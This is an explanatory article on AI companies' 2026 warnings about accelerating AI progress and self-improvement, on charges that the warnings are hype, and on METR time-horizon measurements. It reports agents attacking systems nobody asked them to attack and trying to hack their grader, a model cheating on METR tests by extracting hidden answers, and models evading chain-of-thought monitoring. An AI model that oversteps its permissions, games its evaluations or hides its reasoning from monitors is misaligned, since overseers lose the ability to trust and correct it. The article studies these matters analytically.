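# AI companies' public warnings about the pace of AI progress, and the charge that they are hype

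## What are these warnings, and what does it mean to call them hype?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also warn the public about them. Their leaders have written that AI progress is accelerating, that AI may soon take over building its own successors, and that people could lose control of it. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one such warning, *When AI builds itself*. It said that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and that the world should have the option of slowing down.

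Some experts were skeptical of Anthropic's post. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, had posted that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". The magazine also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, soon after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, took the post more seriously, calling it "arguably the most important development" in an eventful stretch for the company.

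The main frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Many of their warnings appear on company blogs or on the personal sites of chief executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Publishing there requires no outside review, which affects how much weight a reader can give the warnings. By contrast, a scientific journal sends a paper to referees before printing it, an auditor decides which of a company's records to examine, and a company is legally liable for false or misleading statements in the documents it files for a share sale.

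A blog post needs no outside review, and its author picks the data, the time span and the comparison. Anthropic's June post rests partly on internal figures that the company had never published. Anthropic attached caveats to several of them, which a purely promotional post might have left out, though it also chose which caveats to attach. But only Anthropic has these data, so the realistic alternative to a blog post may be no figures at all.

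### Exponential growth and AI that builds AI

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double is called its doubling time. In everyday speech "exponential" just means fast, but exponential growth can be slow, as it is for savings at 2% interest.

Suppose an AI model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and someone tests its successors every four months. The table shows the length of the tasks each model can complete, in hours, under three patterns of growth.

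| Months | Adds one hour each time | Doubles each time | S-curve with a ceiling of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 32 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 7 | 64 | 24.9 |

After four months nobody could tell the patterns apart. After two years the doubling model handles tasks nine times as long as the one that gains an hour at a time. Small changes in the doubling time matter a lot too. Over 28 months, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the starting figure by 16, and a doubling time of four months multiplies it by 128. (Seven and four months are the older and newer rates that Anthropic gives for the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own.)

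The last column shows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. At eight months it is about 7% below true doubling, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. So a trend that has looked exponential so far may still be an S-curve. Anthropic concedes that this is true of its own trends, though it thinks they are unlikely to level off.

Altman has written that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true at every point on an exponential curve, so the impression that progress is about to shoot upward is no sign that anything special is about to happen.

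Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Under ordinary exponential growth the doubling time stays fixed, but with recursive self-improvement it could shrink. If one generation of AI takes 12 months to build the next, and each generation works twice as fast as the last, the steps take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. In theory, any number of generations could then be built in less than 24 months.

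No real process would run like that, because chips take time to make, some experiments can't be hurried, and people may insist on checking the results. Anthropic makes the same point with Amdahl's law from computing, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Still, many people mean something like this runaway when they talk about "the singularity". The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term in a 2005 book, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

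People often use the same name for a much weaker claim, and confusing the two makes the warnings seem either more alarming or sillier than they are. In the weaker version, engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, which speeds up AI research while people still choose the direction. Anthropic says this is happening now, but says of the full version, "We are not there yet".

### Hype and criti-hype

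Blix, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. On that definition, calling something hype makes a factual claim about what the technology can do. Scholars of hype focus more on its purpose. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines hype as exaggerated talk designed to create confidence and persuade people that a technology is desirable and inevitable.

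A claim about a technology is hype if it exceeds the evidence and serves to attract money, attention or authority. A usable definition needs both conditions, because it should exclude boasts that raise money but turn out to be accurate, as well as mistaken overestimates that serve nobody.

Belsunces Gonçalves adds the idea of "deep hype", which means promises of civilisational change set so far in the future that nobody can check them today. This is a fair complaint about some of what the companies write, though a claim that nobody can check yet may still be true. The complaint applies less to a claim such as "task length doubles every four months", which anyone with the right tests can check within a year.

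People can spread inflated claims through alarm as well as through enthusiasm. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's supposed powers and so advertises them. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives the example of software that claims to read people's emotions from their faces. Early debate about such software in the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a concern that assumes the software works. Sharma calls this a "wishful worry". Campaigners then shifted attention to the software's actual harms, and many of them argued that it cannot do what its sellers claim.

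In that example, outsiders accidentally advertised for the sellers. Frontier AI companies issue the warnings themselves, which is a large part of why people distrust the warnings.

### Interest, sincerity and truth

People who call a warning hype may mean that the speaker gains from it, that the speaker doesn't believe it, or that it is false. Any combination of these can be true.

A roofer tells a homeowner that the roof won't last the winter and offers to replace it. The roofer stands to gain from the sale, but may believe the warning and be right, or believe it and be wrong, having mistaken condensation for a leak. A dishonest roofer may invent the fault without climbing up to look, and the roof may be sound or may happen to be failing anyway. A neighbour with nothing to sell could also be right, honestly mistaken, or lying as a prank, and a warning invented as a prank could also happen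 to be true.

The roofer's motive affects how much the homeowner can learn from the verdict. Suppose the street has 100 houses and 20 of the roofs are about to fail. A careful roofer condemns all 20, along with 8 of the 80 sound ones by mistake. If this roofer condemns a roof, the chance that it is failing rises from 20% to 71% (20 out of 28). A greedy roofer condemns all 100, so the chance stays at 20%.

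A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence. The homeowner should then ignore the roofer's word and get someone else to look at the roof, but shouldn't conclude that the roof is sound. The warning would be a reason to think so only if the roofer picked out sound roofs to condemn.

The doubts about Anthropic's June post divide in the same way. The doubt based on the planned share sale is about interest. Giansiracusa said the call to slow down wasn't genuine, which is a doubt about sincerity, and also told Scientific American, "I don't really see the cause for concern", which is a doubt about truth. Someone could accept any one of these doubts and reject the other two.

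Much of the public argument is about the first question. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists and rejects the usual suspicions that the companies are advertising their products' power, distracting people from present harms, or seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they govern. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024, accepts that some of the people most worried about AI have conflicts of interest, but says that many do not and that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting".

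### The warnings up to the end of 2025

The accusation is older than the companies' joint statements. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes it as a familiar charge against Elon Musk, who warned about AI while also developing it. Critics said he wanted to win the race or sell more products.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, but the pause did not happen.

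On 30 May, the heads of the frontier companies signed a shorter text, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with leading academic scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

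The charge of hype came at once. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, replied that present and future dangers both need attention. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement a form of bluffing, but said of its signatories, "They mean well. Most of them."

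The tone became more optimistic in 2024. According to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Altman published an essay that September that didn't mention extinction, and Amodei followed in October with 14,000 words on how well things could go. The suspicion of marketing remained. In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that the companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a less cynical explanation, that people who expect the most from current methods are probably more likely to work at the companies in the first place. If so, the companies would employ many sincere believers who also stand to profit, though their sincerity would not be evidence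 that they are right.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, opened with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and "takeoff" is the field's word for the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Further down, Altman made the much weaker claim that researchers were using AI tools to do AI research faster. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code unaided. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* nevertheless attributed to Altman the claim that AI was already rewriting its own code.

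Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported a heated debate on social media, and IBTimes UK mentioned accusations of "shameless hype". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, charging Altman with trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the likely outcome was far from fine. Altman's essay could strike some readers as too excited and others as too soothing because it promised enormous power and very little trouble.

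OpenAI returned to the subject in a December 2025 blog post, which described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Most leaders of the other technology giants have not issued such warnings. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast, although its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

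The split remained in September 2026. Amodei and Altman spoke in favor of a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued instead that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Executives who play down the danger also have interests. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. By Metz's account, Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

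## What do the companies' posts of 2026 say?

Anthropic and OpenAI set out their views on the pace of AI in seven main texts during 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* came out in January. In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed six days later. On 6 September OpenAI released *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and *Research acceleration*, a set of internal figures. Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and outlined laws to bring one about in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November.

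| Date | Text | Claim about pace | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be 1–2 years away | Disclosure laws and limits on chip exports |
| 4 June | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | Task length doubles every four months | Ways to verify a joint slowdown |
| 10 June | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | The same level is likely if the trend lasts a year or two more | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release |
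| 6 September | Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* | Progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement | Mandatory safety standards and international coordination |
| 6 September | OpenAI, *Research acceleration* | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Mandatory public tracking of self-improvement |
| 12 September | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer | A slower rate of capability gains |
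| 30 November | Amodei, *Part 2* | "Everything is happening faster" | Laws that include a speed limit on self-improvement |

### How fast, and on what evidence?

Amodei's January forecast is about "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive in as little as one or two years, or considerably later.

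The main evidence is the scaling laws, the finding that AI models get predictably better at nearly every mental skill researchers can measure as companies give them more computing power and training. Amodei adds that three years earlier AI could barely write a line of code, and that some very strong engineers now have it write almost all of their code. Outsiders can check much of this, but not the rest of the case, which is his impression from inside Anthropic that he "can feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down."

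It is hard to tell how confident Amodei is in his January essay. Near the start, he wrote that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and named slower progress as the most obvious way he could be wrong. A few pages later, he saw "a very strong chance" that powerful AI would come within the next few years. The two passages conflict, because a very strong chance is a likelihood, and quoting only one of them misrepresents the essay.

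Anthropic's June post has more numbers. It relies on time horizons measured by METR, an independent non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours two years later. Anthropic wrote that if the trend holds, tasks of several days could come into range in 2026 and tasks of weeks in 2027. That wording is, if anything, milder than the trend, since a time horizon that doubled every four months from 12 hours in March 2026 would reach about 57 hours (seven working days) by December and about 460 hours (more than 11 working weeks) by the end of 2027.

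The post's other evidence comes from inside the company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also wrote that Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue, and that this gap separates today's models from one that could design its own successor.

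Six days later, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". In January, his earliest date had also been one or two years away. The predicted date had therefore moved later, which is a reason to be a little wary, but the claim had also become stronger, from "could be" to "likely".

OpenAI's two September posts differ in how much readers can check. Pachocki had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. Pachocki cited "internal results" as the basis but didn't publish them in the essay.

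In the companion post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set this goal in October 2025, along with the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself defined the intern goal and judged that it had met it.

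OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. This figure counts the agents' running time in eight-hour units, whether or not they achieve anything. As eWeek pointed out, it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. OpenAI itself cautioned that it expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many bottlenecks, and that researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

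On 12 September, Amodei made the boldest claim about the present, that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In support, Amodei linked to Anthropic's own account and to *An Alien Mind*, using one company's warning as evidence for another's. This adds some support, since the two companies are rivals with separate data. But six days earlier, OpenAI itself had said only that many of its staff felt agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research.

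Amodei's other reason for alarm was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with equally bad motives could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

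The incident happened, but the internet-wide version is an extrapolation, which Amodei presents as a worry. It assumes that the agents' abilities grow while their behaviour doesn't improve. Pachocki said that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, meaning that it more reliably tried to do the right thing by human standards. But he warned that alignment might not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence.

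### From disclosure to slowing down

The companies asked for much more in November than in January. Amodei began with transparency laws, which aim to make developers of the most capable models disclose their safety procedures and tests. Anthropic had supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China. He thought stronger rules could wait, because regulations often backfire and the people who doubted the danger might be right.

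In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei saw room only for slowing down slightly. If export controls delayed authoritarian countries for a few years, democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

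On 4 June, Anthropic asked for the option to slow down. It expected to slow down itself if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company or country that cheated could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic promised research and discussions on these problems. Giansiracusa's doubt that this was a genuine call to slow down has some support in the text, because Anthropic asked for the ability to slow down and didn't yet ask anyone to do it.

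Amodei's essay of 10 June was more concrete. It modelled AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that oversees aircraft safety. Under the proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo independent testing for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

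The government could block a model that failed. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had already run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei wrote that a company with a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little.

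In January Amodei wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before asking for much more. By June he was writing that "the risks are clearly here". The main change was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. This is good evidence about the risk of cyberattacks. Amodei wrote only that the risks of biological weapons and loss of control "may soon follow" or "may not be far behind". The proposed law would therefore cover one danger that had already appeared and others that were still forecasts.

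In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wrote that governments should then make such standards mandatory and give international coordination top priority.

Pachocki's case for this depends partly on safety methods getting weaker, and would hold to some extent even if progress never sped up. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. It avoids training on this reasoning so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are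 also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI's tests indicate that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable.

Pachocki did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole, but OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. A company could consistently hold both views, since it may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to be the only one that does. This would explain why Pachocki asked for rules that bind everybody, though this position also leaves OpenAI free to continue until such rules exist.

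According to the companion post, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra models in August. Over the following week, the number of chips used for experiments with those models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed. A rule meant to slow AI progress by restricting one kind of model may therefore mostly shift computing power to other models.

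On 12 September Amodei, too, called for slowing down, or "pacing". Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

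Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Amodei's reason was that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades AI companies on their public documentation, quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same and agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

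Ball called the essay "a real reversal". It did reverse Amodei's position on slowing down, which he had called untenable eight months earlier. The obstacles were the same as in January, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the steps might be much harder than others. But he had changed his view of the danger and of what researchers could do with extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and compared the attempt to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could use even an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

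*Part 2* turned the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei wanted risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a law on pacing in general. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training Anthropic's next model. But Amodei still thought pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

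Some people who share the worry found this too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Lifland's disagreement with Amodei depends partly on how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, domestic laws might provide enough time, but if it takes a decade they almost certainly can't. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

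### The argument the posts share

The authors differ on details, but their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI capability has followed a fairly steady upward trend for years.
2. AI now does much of the work of developing AI.
3. This could speed up the trend, perhaps until AI systems build their successors alone.
4. Nobody yet knows how to keep such systems reliably under control.
5. Governments and other institutions move more slowly than AI does.
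6. So they should act before the proof of danger is complete.

The past trend has been observed, and outsiders can repeat many of the measurements. The use of AI inside the companies has also been observed, though mostly only the companies can do so. Institutions are known to be slow. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and Anthropic notes that past arms-control regimes took decades to build.

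The claim that AI will speed up its own development is based partly on observation and partly on extrapolation. Researchers at both companies produce more code with AI than without it, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long as before, so it is less than twice as fast. Most of that time goes to other work, such as deciding what to try and waiting for chips to become free. The prediction that AI systems will build their successors without people is based entirely on extrapolation.

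Anthropic answered the objection that people still make the important decisions. It argued that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, Anthropic said, each person could direct far more work than before. Claude might also learn to choose them, as earlier models learned to explain jokes. The first part of this reply seems stronger to me than the second, because it requires no new ability. But it gives reason to expect faster research with people still in charge, and much less reason to expect AI systems that improve themselves unaided.

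The claim that AI is dangerous also mixes observation and prediction. AI agents have attacked systems without permission, and OpenAI has reported that its monitoring is becoming less reliable. But nobody has observed a loss of control over AI on the scale the posts warn about. The argument depends on this claim, because fast progress and slow governments would be no reason for urgency if the technology were harmless.

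The case for starting early on legislation holds even if the recent speed-up proves temporary. If a law takes three years to pass and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, that length grows by a factor of 512 before the law passes. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 35. Even at that rate, lawmakers who began with 12-hour tasks in mind would end up regulating models that can do tasks of more than ten working weeks. The case would be much weaker if the trend levelled off soon.

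No measurement can settle whether governments should act now, because that requires weighing the risks of acting late against those of acting early. Late rules may fail to prevent a disaster, but early ones may target the wrong thing and then be hard to repeal. Amodei used the risks of acting early to argue for limited rules in January 2026, and the risk of acting late to argue for binding ones that June. These positions are consistent if the evidence changed as much as Amodei thinks, but a reader who finds the new evidence unconvincing can find a good argument for waiting in Amodei's own essays.

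### The hedges

Short accounts of the posts tend to leave out their qualifications. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened by reporting that Amodei was warning of an imminent "real danger" of damage to civilisation unless people acted quickly and wisely. In the essay, Amodei used "real danger" in a comparison, writing that the world was "considerably closer" to it in 2026 than in 2023. He also rejected the view that AI is bound to turn against people, or even that theory alone makes this probable, and he thought the odds were good if people acted decisively. The urgency Axios reported is in the essay, however, and its closing pages refer to the "imminence" of the issue.

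Reporters sometimes include the companies' caveats. Fortune (2026) reported that people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

In its June post, Anthropic called full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgement can't come from more computing power and data, or because the world runs short of chips or electricity. In the second, which Anthropic thought most likely given its evidence, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors by themselves. Even then, Anthropic expected most people's lives to change more slowly than the technology, since more intelligence doesn't shorten the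 decades it takes to see a drug's long-term effects or bring an election forward.

Anthropic included the possibility of a stalled trend only "for completeness", so this is a weaker concession than it looks. The company also expected major changes even if AI stopped improving altogether, as businesses learned to use the models they already had.

These qualifications make the posts more honest than their summaries, but they also make some of the claims nearly impossible to refute. Amodei says powerful AI could be a year away or much further off, so no arrival date would prove him wrong. Other claims are easier to check. By the end of 2027, METR or a similar organization should know whether models can do tasks that take people weeks, provided that its tests can measure tasks that long. By March 2028, it should also be clear whether OpenAI has an automated AI researcher, though someone other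 than OpenAI should decide what counts as one.

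## Do the companies' figures show exponential progress?

The best evidence of exponential progress in *When AI builds itself* comes from METR, not from Anthropic's own records. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, and that a computer can grade, has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth had not slowed by November 2026. Anthropic's internal figures show that its staff produce much more with Claude than without it, but most of those figures cover too short a period, or measure the wrong thing, to show that AI progress itself is exponential.

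### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that have a clear goal and that a program can grade. The set METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.
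2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where this doesn't work, as with 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. Each AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t). Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, a is the model's ability, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

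According to The Decoder, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) and about four hours to train an image model that is hard to fool.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 12 hours.

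A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Does the horizon double every four months or every seven?

Anthropic gave time horizons for three of its own models: about 4 minutes in March 2024, about 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The first increase is about four and a half doublings, or one every 2.7 months. The second is about three doublings, or one every four months. Anthropic wrote that the rate of improvement was accelerating, but the rate slowed across these three examples.

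This slowdown may be an artefact of the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon can jump across that range without much change in its ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anthropic's step from 4 minutes to 90 crosses most of that 2-to-30-minute range, so a doubling time of four months is a better guide to the recent pace than one of 2.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

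The doubling time also depends on the starting model. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year before Claude Opus 3, and also had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Counting from GPT-4, the increase to 12 hours took three years, or one doubling every 4.8 months.

METR reduces this problem by fitting a line through many leading models. In January 2026 it estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, and 130.8 days (a little over four months) since 2023. Anthropic's "seven months" and "four months" are both reasonable summaries, for different periods. But part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in METR's set of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, with a margin of error from 129 to 211 days.

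The table shows what each rate implies for March 2027, one year after Anthropic's last data point, and allows for uncertainty about the starting figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Horizon in March 2026 | A year later, doubling every seven months | A year later, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
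| 5.3 hours (low end) | 17 hours | 42 hours |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 39 hours | 96 hours |
| 66 hours (high end) | 217 hours | 528 hours |

Starting from the central estimate for Opus 4.6, the slower rate leads to tasks of about one working week and the faster rate to tasks of more than two working weeks. But the full range runs from two working days to thirteen working weeks, mostly because the starting point is so uncertain. It would take nearly three years for the gap between the two rates to make as much difference as the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 already does.

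Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test contains few very long tasks, that METR often has to guess how long those take people, and that the best models now solve nearly everything else. METR also reported in March 2026 that most reasonable changes to the statistical method lower the recent 50% horizons, and that many of them raise the horizons at 80% reliability.

The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change the time between doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder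 tasks, which could still distort the trend, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

### Newer models have outgrown the test

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A month later, cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

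In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the same title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

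This provides a rough check on Anthropic's June post. Starting from 12 hours in March, a doubling time of seven months would give about 22 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest model, and a doubling time of four months would give 34. A working week is about 40 hours, which is closer to the faster trend. The check is rough because the starting figure is so uncertain and METR changed its tasks in between. Still, tasks of several days came into range in 2026, as Anthropic had written they could.

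### Tasks without an answer key

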